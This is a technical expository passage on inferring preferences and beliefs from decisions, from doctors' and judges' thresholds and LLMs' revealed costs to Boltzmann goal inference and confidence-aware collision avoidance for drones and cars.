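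In general, if the doctor multiplies the true odds by k, the observer overstates her cost ratio by the same factor. A doctor with accurate beliefs and an 18-to-1 ratio would treat the same patients, so the observer could not tell the two apart even with unlimited data. The difference still matters in practice, because an accurate risk calculator would change only the first doctor's decisions, and software that copied her apparent values would use a ratio she does not hold.

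### Comparing thresholds between groups

The same problem affects a test for unfair treatment. Laidlaw and Russell suggest dividing the decisions by an attribute, such as whether patients have insurance, and estimating c separately for each group. They prove that if the values of c are equal, the decision rule satisfies group calibration. This criterion requires that the doctor can be described as comparing a score with a single threshold, where patients with the same score are equally likely to be ill whatever their group.

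Comparing thresholds avoids a weakness of comparing outcomes. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose probability of having had a heart attack is at least 0.1, but uninsured patients wait longer to come in and so tend to be sicker. A larger share of the treated uninsured patients will then turn out to have had heart attacks, which might suggest that she requires stronger evidence before treating them, even though her threshold is the same for both groups.

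Laidlaw and Russell also claim the converse, that unequal values of c violate group calibration if some patients' probabilities fall between them. Their proof of this is less secure because it replaces the average risk above a threshold within one group with the average for all patients. That step is justified only under further assumptions, such as that both groups have the same distribution of risk. An observer can report that the thresholds differ without relying on this result.

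But different thresholds can also come from inaccurate beliefs. Suppose the doctor has c = 0.1 for everyone and judges insured patients accurately, but halves the true odds for uninsured ones. She then treats uninsured patients only when their true probability of a heart attack is at least 2/11, or about 0.18. The test gives a cost ratio of 9 for insured patients and 4.5 for uninsured ones, as though she cared half as much about missing a heart attack in someone without insurance. The test can also miss a real difference in values, if her beliefs about the two groups happen to cancel it out.

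Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) make the corresponding distinction for bail decisions, where racial bias can come from preferences or from inaccurate stereotypes. They measure discrimination regardless of its source, and estimate that it accounts for more than two-thirds of the average gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City. That may be enough to show a problem exists, but a remedy may depend on the source. Better risk information could correct a false belief, but would not by itself change a preference.

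### Testing judges' predictions

Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes this decision as depending on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) examines when such decisions can show that a judge's predictions are wrong, regardless of the judge's values.

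Without further assumptions, data on a judge's decisions can never rule out that every detention was justified. The judge's values might depend on every characteristic of the defendant, or the judge might have learned something in the courtroom that the data do not contain. And nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court.

Rambachan adds two assumptions. The first is an exclusion restriction: some characteristics can affect the judge's decision only through the predicted risk. For example, a judge might value the release of defendants of different races differently, but care about a record of missed court dates only because it predicts that the defendant will miss another. The second is a limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear. He can calculate this limit because the court assigns judges to cases almost at random.

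Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants with a clean record, and 8 of them fail to appear. If the 10 she detains would all have failed to appear too, the total would be 18, so at most 18 of every 100 such defendants would fail to appear if all were released. A stricter judge sees similar defendants and releases 60 of every 100, of whom 6 fail to appear. At most 12 of the 40 he detains, or 30%, would therefore have failed to appear.

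Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have a record of missed dates, and half of them fail to appear. Private information cannot justify this pattern. If his beliefs were accurate, his predicted risk of failure to appear would average 50% for the released defendants and at most 30% for the detained ones. He would then have released someone whose risk he put at 50% or more and detained someone whose risk he put at 30% or less, which no single threshold allows. Rambachan looks for such misrankings judge by judge, and lets each judge have different values and private information.

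Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. Courthouse News quotes the same lower bound from the version he published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024. These judges underreacted to differences in risk, meaning that their beliefs differed too little between defendants with predictably low and predictably high risk. For instance, a judge might estimate the risk for two groups at 20% and 40% when the true rates are 10% and 50%.

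The result depends on the exclusion restriction. If a judge gives young defendants a second chance out of principle, but the analyst has assumed that age matters only for risk, the test may misclassify that leniency as a prediction error. Rambachan reports that the result holds under a range of such restrictions, so this kind of misclassification is less likely to explain the whole result.

The test also misses some errors. The doctor who doubles everyone's odds still ranks her patients correctly and makes exactly the same decisions as an accurate doctor with c = 1/19, so she would pass. The test can show that some decisions are incompatible with accurate beliefs, but it does not establish that a judge who passes has accurate beliefs, and it does not recover that judge's loss parameter.

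### Asking for the probabilities separately

A more direct approach is to ask the decision maker how likely the outcome is. This can be unreliable with people, because a doctor who has just treated a patient may report a probability that justifies the treatment. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the approach to large language models, which can give the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

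They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, the last with both high and minimal reasoning effort. The cases came from four medical domains: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and infant crying, where the question was whether the baby had colic. A model received the same patient description in two separate conversations, giving the probability of the condition in one and either making a diagnosis or deferring the decision in the other.

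Yamin and colleagues then looked for the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities. They assumed noisy rationality with a fixed amount of noise and interpreted only the ratios between the costs, because the decisions do not determine their overall scale.

They also asked the models to state the relative costs directly. All the models tended to state a higher relative cost for a false negative than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues then calculated how often the stated costs and the implied costs, each combined with the relevant probabilities, predicted the actual decision. The table gives these percentages, averaged over the four domains.

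| Model | Costs it stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, with the reference probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |

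The fitted costs predict every model's decisions better, but they have an advantage because they were fitted to those same decisions. Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look, because several models deferred almost every time with the ordinary prompt, which led to a fitted deferral cost near zero. A model that always defers is perfectly predictable, but its decisions show almost nothing about how it weighs a false negative against a false positive.

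Another difficulty, shown in the last two columns, is that putting a probability in the prompt made the models more decisive, which raised the implied cost of deferring. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate, which should have changed nothing if the prompt had only supplied information about the patient.

### Changing the costs or the probabilities

Yamin and colleagues next told the models which costs to use. The implied ratios usually moved towards the target, but they often stopped short or overshot, and sometimes moved the wrong way. DeepSeek R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, meaning that its ratios covered between 80% and 120% of the distance.

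These experiments also tested whether the division into beliefs and costs could predict the effect of an intervention. For each model and domain, Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the loss would fall if the model adopted the new costs it was given and kept its beliefs. The correlation with the actual reduction was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs implied by the model's new decisions. The second figure is weaker evidence because it uses the new decisions to predict their own effect, but it suggests that the first prediction failed mainly because the models did not fully adopt the costs they were given.

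Supplying accurate probabilities had less predictable effects. If it had corrected the models' beliefs without changing their implied costs, performance should have improved most where the beliefs were worst, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. The correlation was 0.75 when the prediction also allowed the implied costs to change, though this prediction again used the new decisions. Supplying the probabilities evidently changed the models' apparent preferences too.

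The method assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues tested this in several ways. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the same question changed them by less than 2%. The estimates therefore tolerate random errors, but a consistent error would not average out. If a model acted on odds twice as high as those it reported, its implied cost ratio would be wrong by about a factor of two, just like the doctor's.

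A more direct check tests whether the stated probability captures all the model's information about the patient's condition. If it does, learning the true diagnosis should not help someone who already has that probability predict the model's decision. Yamin and colleagues used this check to compare two ways of asking for the probability. For three of the four models, mentioning the costs made the answer a worse summary of the model's information, so they left the costs out. An analyst could apply the same check to doctors, though it too would miss a doctor who doubles the odds in her head before deciding but reports the original figure.

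### Probability weighting

A person can also know the right probability and still give it the wrong weight when making a decision. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Laidlaw and Russell assume that decision makers minimise expected loss. They leave the question of how prospect theory would affect IDT to future work.

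The effect on c is similar to that of a wrong belief, but its size depends on the threshold. Suppose, to take a deliberately strong example, that a doctor acts on the square root of the true odds. If c = 0.1, she treats when the square root is at least 1/9, which means true odds of at least 1 to 81. An observer would interpret her 9-to-1 cost ratio as 81-to-1. A doctor with c = 0.5 would be unaffected, because the square root of even odds is still even. A doctor with c = 0.8 considers a needless treatment four times as bad as a missed case, but would seem to consider it sixteen times as bad. Such weighting therefore makes people's trade-offs look more extreme than they are, in whichever direction they already lean.

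Asking the doctor for the probability does not remove this error, because she can report it correctly and still weight it wrongly when she decides. An analyst would have to measure the weighting separately, for example by offering her choices between lotteries with known prizes and odds, and then assume that she weighs a patient's risk in the same way. Some of the robot models in a later section include this weighting in their predictions of people.

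## Inferring a goal from noisy actions

Standard IDT cannot account for a mistake such as the tired doctor's decision to send home a patient at 0.40. Noisy rationality treats that decision as improbable rather than impossible. A robot can apply the same model to each step a person takes to infer where they are going.

### The Boltzmann formula

Suppose a person in state s has goal g, and Q(s, a; g) is the Q-value of action a for someone with that goal. The probability that she takes the action is

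P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′; g)),

where β (beta) is the rationality coefficient and the sum covers every action a′ available to her. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

The relative probability of two actions depends only on β and the difference between their Q-values, because the sum cancels. If Q is measured in metres of walking, she takes the best step about 2.7 times as often as one that makes her walk a metre longer when β = 1, and about 20 times as often when β = 3. She chooses at random when β = 0, and almost always takes the best action when β is large.

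A value of β can be interpreted only if the unit of Q is known. A β of 1 per metre is the same as 0.01 per centimetre. If a designer switched to centimetres and left β at 1, the model would make a step that wastes 10 centimetres about 22,000 times less likely than the best step.

The formula is Luce's ratio rule with the strength of each option set to exp(β × Q). The ratio rule alone does not explain why strength should grow exponentially with value. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) describes one explanation from economists, who call the formula the logit model. In this account, each option also has hidden advantages or drawbacks, which follow a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution. The person always picks what is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything she cares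 about.

Another justification for the Boltzmann formula is the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose an observer knows only the average Q-value of a person's actions. Many distributions over actions have this average, and the principle is to choose the least predictable one, which is the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a). Maximising the entropy with the average fixed gives log p(a) = β × Q(a) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. This argument supports the formula as an assumption when one knows little else, but it is not evidence that people behave this way.

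Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, list several groups that arrived at the formula at about the same time for different reasons. Among them were Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. In their inverse planning, the formula supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which becomes

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) × P(g).

### Two goals and one step

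Take the woman who is crossing a room. She is at (0, 0), the door (A) is at (4, 0) and the desk (B) is at (0, 4), with distances in metres. She can step one metre east, north, west or south. The Q-value of a step is minus the length of the path through it, meaning the step itself plus the straight line from there to the goal, as in the drone model of Fisac and colleagues. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

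| Step | Q if heading for A | Probability | Q if heading for B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | −4 | 0.560 | −5.12 | 0.182 |
| North | −5.12 | 0.182 | −4 | 0.560 |
| West | −6 | 0.076 | −5.12 | 0.182 |
| South | −5.12 | 0.182 | −6 | 0.076 |

She steps east. If the robot considered the two goals equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is now 0.560 / (0.560 + 0.182), or 0.75.

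Because the two goals are symmetric, the sum in the formula is the same for both and cancels. The probability of A after a step east is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−1.12β)), which depends only on β and the 1.12 metres that the step would waste on the way to B.

If she takes another step, the robot calculates new Q-values from her new position and multiplies again. The table gives the probability of A after one or two steps for three values of β.

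| β | East | East, then east | East, then north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.48 |

The steps are the same in every row, so the robot's confidence depends as much on the assumed β as on her behaviour. If she steps north after the step east, she reaches (1, 1), which is equally far from both goals, and all three robots return to about even odds, including the one with β = 3, which had been nearly certain of her goal.

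### Yes-or-no decisions as a special case

The same formula applies to the doctor who decides whether to treat a patient. Her Q-values are minus her expected losses: −c × (1 − q) for "yes" and −(1 − c) × q for "no", where q is the patient's probability of a heart attack. Subtracting the second from the first leaves q − c. The log-odds of "yes" are therefore β(q − c), and

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − c))).

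For a patient exactly at the threshold c, the probability of "yes" is 1/2. As β grows, this probability approaches 0 for every patient below c and 1 for every patient above it, so the model approaches the threshold rule of standard IDT.

With a finite β, an observer can fit decisions that break the threshold rule. Under that rule, the doctor's first six decisions put c between 0.08 and 0.13. With β = 20, those decisions are most probable when c is about 0.12. Adding the patient she sent home at 0.40 raises the best-fitting value to about 0.19, so one tired decision changes her apparent cost ratio from about 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

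### Setting beta too high or too low

Suppose people in the room walk with β = 1 and go to the door and the desk equally often. Of every 100 people whose first step is east, about 75 are going to the door and 25 to the desk. A robot that assumes β = 3 gives the desk a probability of 3%, because tripling β cubes the odds in favour of the door in this example, from about 3:1 to about 29:1. If the robot acts whenever it is 95% sure, it will act after one step east and be wrong about a quarter of the time.

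A robot that assumes β = 0.1 gives the door a probability of only 0.53 after the same step. It favours the same goal, but understating β means it needs more steps before it can commit. Overstating β in this example leads to confident mistakes.

Ghosal and colleagues prove two results that help explain this asymmetry. The first is that a higher assumed β concentrates the robot's probability on fewer explanations. The second is that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If a woman heading for the door mistakenly steps north, the probability of that step under her true goal is at most exp(−1.12β), which is 33% for β = 1 and 3% for β = 3.

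They also claim that if a person never errs, her true reward function is among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof leaves out the sum in the formula, which also depends on the reward function, so the claim does not hold in general. Suppose a woman takes one step east towards a goal 100 metres away. At any finite β above zero, that step fits a goal 4 metres to the east slightly better than the true one, because a step to the side would waste more distance if the goal were near. Understating β can therefore change which goal the robot favours, as well as how sure it is.

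Researchers often leave β at 1 anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers methods that train AI systems on people's judgements, such as which of two outputs they prefer. It describes 1 as the implicit value in the usual model and adds that β cannot be identified without a known reward function for calibration. This is because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the room, the known distances fix the scale of the rewards, so a robot can estimate β from her steps as she walks.

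Ghosal and colleagues tested how much calibration helps. In small grid worlds, simulated people gave demonstrations, compared two paths or told a robot when to stop. The robot either assumed β = 1 or first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about known rewards. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. Estimating β helped most when the simulated people were very noisy, and gave results close to those from using the true value.

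They also ran a study with seven real users. The controls for giving demonstrations were deliberately slippery, and estimating β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be. Calibration also requires telling people what goal to pursue, which a robot cannot do with a stranger crossing a room.

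Understating β can do more harm when the robot chooses its own questions. In one simulation, people were poor at demonstrations and very good at comparisons. When the robot assumed β = 1 for both, it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and chose worse questions.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents QVIRL, a method that estimates a probability distribution over reward functions in problems too large for most earlier methods of this kind. A designer still has to choose β. The researchers picked four values that ranged from random to optimal behaviour in a grid world, and paired each true value for the demonstrator with each value the learner might assume. They ran these pairings with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the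 best action.

With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less consistent demonstrator than the real one. Overall, Bajgar and colleagues conclude that slightly underestimating β appears better than overestimating it. The study used simulated demonstrators that followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so it isolates the effect of a wrong β and does not show that a low β protects a robot from other kinds of error.

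The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) included simulated people whose mistakes didn't fit the noisy-rationality model, such as those who looked only a few steps ahead. Always modelling them as noisily rational with β = 10 impaired inference far more than the differences between their kinds of irrationality did.

### Do people infer preferences this way?

Inverse planning began as a theory of human observers, so psychologists can test it on people. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), Jern, Lucas and Kemp tested it using single choices instead of walks. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of candy, though a few showed a single bag with no alternative. The chosen bag always contained a particular candy, X, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked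 X.

In the model, a bag's value is the sum of the values of its candies. The model uses the Boltzmann formula to predict choices and Bayes' rule to infer the candies' values from those choices. Jern and colleagues later illustrated it with a simple case in which each candy is worth 1 or 2 and the expected value of candy X is 1.40 before any choice. If someone chooses X over candy A, the expected value of X rises to 1.51. If she chooses X over both A and candy B, it rises to 1.56. If she instead chooses a bag with both A and X over one with only B, it rises only to 1.45, because she may have wanted A or simply more candy.

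The model's ranking differed from the students' average ranking by an average of 2.3 places. The average difference was 17.8 places for a model that used only how likely each choice would be if the person liked X best, and 7.0 for one that used only how surprising the choice was. Jern and colleagues also tried simple rules based on features of the choice, such as the number of candies the person gave up. For most students, these rules needed at least four features to match the first model.

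A parallel experiment with 42 other students replaced the candies with electric shocks, and the students judged how tolerable the person found one of them. The results were more mixed. In Jern and colleagues' 2017 analysis, the rank correlation between the model and the average ranking was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. But for 21 of the 39 students they analysed in the shock condition, a single-feature rule fit better than the model. The rules had an advantage because Jern and colleagues fitted them to each student's answers, while the model had no fitted parameters. Still, the best feature varied from student to student, so people may not all judge unpleasant choices in the same way.

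These results support the idea that people work backwards from choices, but they give little reason to prefer the exponential formula over other models. The probit model, in which the hidden factors follow a normal distribution, gave correlations of 0.97 and 0.90. A rule that makes choice probabilities proportional to value gave 0.96 for candies, but only 0.71 for shocks.

A further experiment tested whether observers expect other people to be consistent. If someone always picks what she values most, seeing her repeat a choice adds no information about her preference. The 30 participants still treated repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference, as a noisy model predicts. Observers can also use decision speed, which the formula leaves out. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that a choice shows which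 option someone prefers but little about how strongly, and that the speed of the decision can reveal this strength.

All of this concerns how people interpret others. People could use a noisy-rationality model to judge a walker even if real walkers do not follow it, but the accuracy of a robot's predictions depends on how walkers behave.

### What the formula assumes

The sum in the formula requires the robot to know which actions the person can take. Suppose a chair that the robot has not noticed stops the woman from stepping north. A step east is then much weaker evidence that she wants the door, because people heading for the desk also have to go round the chair. With β = 3, the probability that she wants the door should be 0.67, but the robot still puts it at 0.97. Even a complete list of actions can distort the estimate if it includes several near-identical options, because the formula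 counts each separately.

The robot also has to know the Q-values as she sees them, and so what she believes about the room. Even if her beliefs are correct, the Q-values depend on how the robot expects her to continue. The example used the straight-line distance for the rest of her path. If she could only move along the grid, a step east on the way to the desk would waste 2 metres instead of 1.12, and at β = 1 the probability that her goal is the door would be 0.88 instead of 0.75. Bajgar and colleagues assume that she will act optimally after the current step, while Ghosal and colleagues assume, for demonstrations, that she will keep making noisy choices and that she allows for this when choosing the current step.

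The robot also assumes that her errors are independent given the Q-values. At β = 1, two steps east raise the probability that she is heading for the door to 0.92 because the robot treats them as separate pieces of evidence. If she is heading for the desk and takes both steps to avoid the same wet patch, the second step adds almost no evidence about her goal, but the robot counts it in full. On a longer detour, each step would make the robot more certain of the wrong goal.

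Finally, the formula makes worse errors rarer. This is plausible for a walker, who may waste a few centimetres but seldom sets off in the wrong direction. It fits the doctor less well. With c = 0.1 and β = 20, she would treat 12% of patients who certainly had no heart attack, because a needless treatment does little harm, but would send home only about one in 66 million patients who were certainly having one. Real doctors also make mistakes such as reading the wrong chart, and these are not millions of times rarer when the patient is very ill.

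*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions an alternative in which every question has the same probability of a wrong answer, much like the constant error rate that Robertson and colleagues used for their experts. An analyst could combine this with the Boltzmann formula by adding a small fixed chance of a random decision, so that a single misread chart would have little effect on the estimate of c.

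## Estimating how far to trust the human model

The drone that Fisac and colleagues built re-estimates β after every step a person takes, rather than keeping it fixed, and uses it as a measure of confidence in its model of that person. When confidence is high, the drone predicts a narrow path for the person and flies close to its own preferred route. As confidence falls, its predictions spread out, which should make it give the person more room.

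### Updating β after each step

The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the values ran from 0.05 to 10, for example, each would be 1.8 times the one before. A short list keeps the update fast enough to run in flight. After each step, the drone works out the woman's action from her change of position and calculates how probable that action was under each β. It then applies Bayes' rule as before, with values of β in place of goals.

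Suppose she starts at (0, 0), the drone knows she wants the door at (4, 0), and she can take the same four one-metre steps as in the earlier example. For simplicity, assume β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 10. If β is 0.05, she walks almost at random and steps east with probability 0.263. If β is 10, she steps east almost every time. One step east therefore raises the probability that β = 10 from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.263), or 0.79.

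If she steps north instead, the likelihoods are 0.249 for β = 0.05 and 0.000013 for β = 10, and the probability of β = 10 falls to about 0.00005. The drop is this large partly because the list has no moderate values of β. If the list also included β = 1, with equal priors on all values, the probability of β = 1 after the step north would be 42%.

The two-value example also shows that the drone's confidence falls much faster than it rises. Even someone walking almost at random takes the best of four steps about a quarter of the time, so a step east multiplies the odds of β = 10 by at most about four. The step north divides them by nearly 19,000.

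### Letting old evidence fade

This asymmetry is useful for safety, but on its own it would keep the drone's confidence in its model low long after the model had started working again. Suppose the woman steps north once to avoid a spill, then walks four steps east and one south to the door. When she arrives, the probability of β = 10 is still only about 2%, even though every step after the first was sensible.

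Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a quantity that can change during the walk. Between observations, the drone moves its probabilities part of the way back towards an even spread. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, writes this drift as

b′(β) = (1 − ε) × b(β) + ε × b₀(β),

where b(β) is the current probability of a value, b₀(β) is its initial probability and ε is now the chance that β has been drawn afresh since the last step. The table follows the probability of β = 10 through the step north and the next three steps, with no drift and with ε = 0.1.

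| Latest step | No drift | Drift with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| East | 0.0002 | 0.17 |
| East | 0.0008 | 0.49 |
| East | 0.003 | 0.78 |

The drift keeps each value's probability from falling close to zero before the next observation, so the drone regains most of its confidence after three sensible steps.

Allowing for drift also helps the drone detect when the human model starts to fail after a long run of successes. Suppose the door is 14 metres away and she has walked ten steps straight towards it. Without drift, the odds in favour of β = 10 are about 630,000 to 1. A step north reduces them to 34 to 1, so the drone still predicts a straight path. With ε = 0.1, the same step cuts the probability of β = 10 to less than 0.1%.

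A larger ε makes the drone react faster and regain confidence in the human model faster. The faster recovery can be a drawback, because some of the confidence returns over time without new evidence that the model works.

### Inferring the goal as well

So far the drone has known where she is going. If it has only a list of possible goals, it can keep a probability for every combination of goal and β and update them all together. Suppose the goals are the door at (4, 0) and the desk at (0, 4), and the four combinations start out equally likely. After one step north, the probability that she wants the desk is 0.84, and the probability of β = 10 is 0.66. When the door was the only possible goal, the same step made β = 10 very unlikely, but now the step is consistent with walking to the desk. A first step west instead fits neither goal and reduces the probability of β = 10 to about 0.00003.

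Joint inference requires a lot of computation when the model has many unknown parameters, or parameters that can take any value. In such cases, Fisac and colleagues keep a single running estimate of the parameter and update only β by Bayes' rule. Their drone, for example, estimates a person's walking speed by averaging recent measurements. They suggest that a robot could also use a drop in confidence to decide when to re-estimate parameters that require too much computation to update continuously.

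### From confidence to a forecast

To predict where she will be, the drone uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate the probability of each possible next position for each β. It repeats the calculation from each of those positions for as many steps as it needs, then averages the forecasts, weighting each by the current probability of its β.

After one step east towards the known door, the forecast assigns a probability of 85% to another step east and about 5% to each of the other three directions. After a step north, it assigns between 24% and 26% to each of the four directions.

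Suppose the drone's planned path passes one metre to her left as she takes her next step, and the drone may follow it only if the chance that she moves there is below 1%. After she has taken one step east, the chance is 5%, so the drone has to wait or go round. After three steps, the chance is below 1%, so it may pass.

### The planner and its safety certificate

The drone plans its route with a simple model in which it can change velocity instantly. In reality it has to tilt to accelerate, and wind may push it, so it cannot follow the planned route exactly. Fisac and colleagues handle this with FaSTrack, an existing method that calculates the largest possible tracking error before the flight and supplies a controller that keeps the error within that bound. For their drone, this gives a box around each planned position that contains the drone as long as disturbances stay within the limits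 assumed in the calculation.

They define a collision as the drone entering a square with 0.3-metre sides centred on the person, at any height. The planner enlarges this square by the dimensions of the tracking box. It adds up the forecast probability that she will be inside the resulting rectangle at a given moment, and rejects the planned position if the total exceeds 1%.

The probability of a collision anywhere along the route is harder to calculate because it depends on how her positions at different moments are related. Treating the risks at each moment as independent overestimates the total, since someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a fraction of a second later. With a 1% risk at each of 20 moments, this assumption would give a total of 18%. Fisac and colleagues instead use the largest risk at any single moment, which in this example is 1%.

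They acknowledge that this is optimistic. If different possible walks would bring her into the drone's way at different moments, a 1% risk at each of 20 moments could add up to 20%. They argue that constant replanning reduces the danger, because the drone can change course when the estimated risk rises. This is reasonable, but 1% is still not a limit on the risk of the whole flight. Bajcsy calls the approximation "a tight lower bound of an upper bound", because it understates the risk over time but assumes the worst tracking error at each moment. The figure can therefore be above or below the true risk.

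Fisac and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee than the one in their introduction, where they promise collision-free flight "with arbitrarily high probability". At each planned moment, the probability of a collision is no greater than the forecast probability that the woman is inside the enlarged rectangle. This holds if the drone's dynamics and disturbances are as assumed and the forecast gives the right probabilities for her position. The guarantee doesn't limit the risk of the route as a whole or protect against a wrong forecast. Estimating β makes the forecast less likely to stay wrong for long, but the proof doesn't establish how much less likely.

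A threshold for each moment also has a less obvious weakness, because every position can pass when the forecast is very uncertain. Suppose the woman were equally likely to be anywhere in the drone's room, a square with sides of 3.66 metres. A square with sides of 0.3 metres would contain her with probability 0.67%, so every position would pass the 1% test before the planner allowed for tracking error. Lengthening the smaller square's sides by 7 centimetres would be just enough to make every position fail. Bajcsy describes a related effect in the drone's forecasts. As they reach further ahead, a smaller share of the positions she could reach has a probability above 1%, so the planner ignores a larger share of them.

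### The test on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system, 16 walks in each of three environments. They replayed the walks while a simulated drone flew to its own goal, and measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to arrive. They compared the drone that estimates β with one that fixed β at 0.05 and one that fixed it at 10.

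| Environment | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear floor, known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Spill that the drone does not know about | Greater with estimated β, which almost always kept a safe distance | Shorter with estimated β |
| Two known goals, then one that is not on the list | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

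Estimating β did not hurt performance when the human model was right, and it helped in both environments where the model was incomplete. In the spill environment it improved both safety and speed, so the added safety did not come simply from the drone waiting.

The drone with β = 0.05 also came closer to people around the spill, although one would expect low confidence to make it cautious. One possible reason is that, at a very low β, the model predicts that a person will pick a new direction at almost every step and so stay near where she is, which is different from having an unknown destination. After nine random steps of one metre, she would typically be about 3 metres from her starting point. The model gives a steady walk of nine steps north a probability of roughly 4 in a million, though anyone with a reason to go north would walk that way.

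In this comparison, the recorded people could not react to the simulated drone. This fits the assumption that the drone alone is responsible for avoiding collisions, but it leaves out much of what happens when people and a drone share a room. The two fixed values of β are also extremes, so the comparison cannot show that estimating β is better than fixing it at a sensible value, such as 1.

Fisac and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie 2.0 drone around a real person, which showed that the method can run on hardware in real time. They did not repeat the comparison with fixed values in this demonstration, so the evidence for a benefit comes from the replayed walks.

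### From pedestrians to cars

*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, a journal article by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, extended the work. Bajcsy's account of the extended method uses only five values of β and adds simulated cars. One car swerves round a pothole that is missing from the predictor's model, and another turns onto an unmapped access road. In both cases the forecast widens soon after the driver departs from the model. The direction of the β scale varies between these works. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), an infinite β means that the predictor does not use its model.

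These methods still need a list of goals and a reward function, which are hard to write down for city traffic. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, therefore applied model confidence to Trajectron++, a neural network that uses the road layout and the movements of nearby vehicles to predict how drivers will steer and accelerate. The network gives a bell-shaped distribution for each control. They divided its variance by β, which is 1 at full confidence and 0.03 at the lowest, where the distribution is almost six times as wide as at full confidence.

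The method takes a range of likely controls from the adjusted distribution, then finds every position that the other car could reach within three seconds by staying in that range. Calculating this set from scratch is too slow on the road, so a second neural network, trained in advance, gives the set for any range of controls. The self-driving car can then check for a possible collision in about 4 milliseconds.

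The confidence adjustment was tested on two recorded traffic scenes of a kind rare in the training data. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane as the self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second. With the adjustment, the car detects a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and brakes gently to a halt. Without it, the car detects the danger at 10 metres, brakes as hard as it can and still hits the other car. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign while the cars around him stay still, so the network predicted that he would too. The car detects the danger at 48 metres with the adjustment and at 6 metres without it, and again avoids a crash only with the adjustment.

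Two scenes can illustrate the method but not show how often it works, especially since Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest β by hand so that the car behaved safely in both. The "assurances" in their title also apply only while the driver's controls stay within the predicted range. That range covers the middle 7.5% of the adjusted distribution, which even at the lowest confidence is only about the middle 41% of the network's original distribution for each control. The set of positions allows for a driver who stays at the edge of the range for the full three seconds, but a driver who steers or brakes outside the range can leave the set.

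### More people and faster updates

A robot in a shop or a care home has to track several people at once. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) keeps the joint inference over goals and β but replaces the exact forecast with random samples. The program draws 8,192 combinations of goal and β according to their current probabilities, simulates a noisy walk for each, and counts how many walks end up in each part of the room. The walks are independent, so a graphics processor can simulate them all in parallel.

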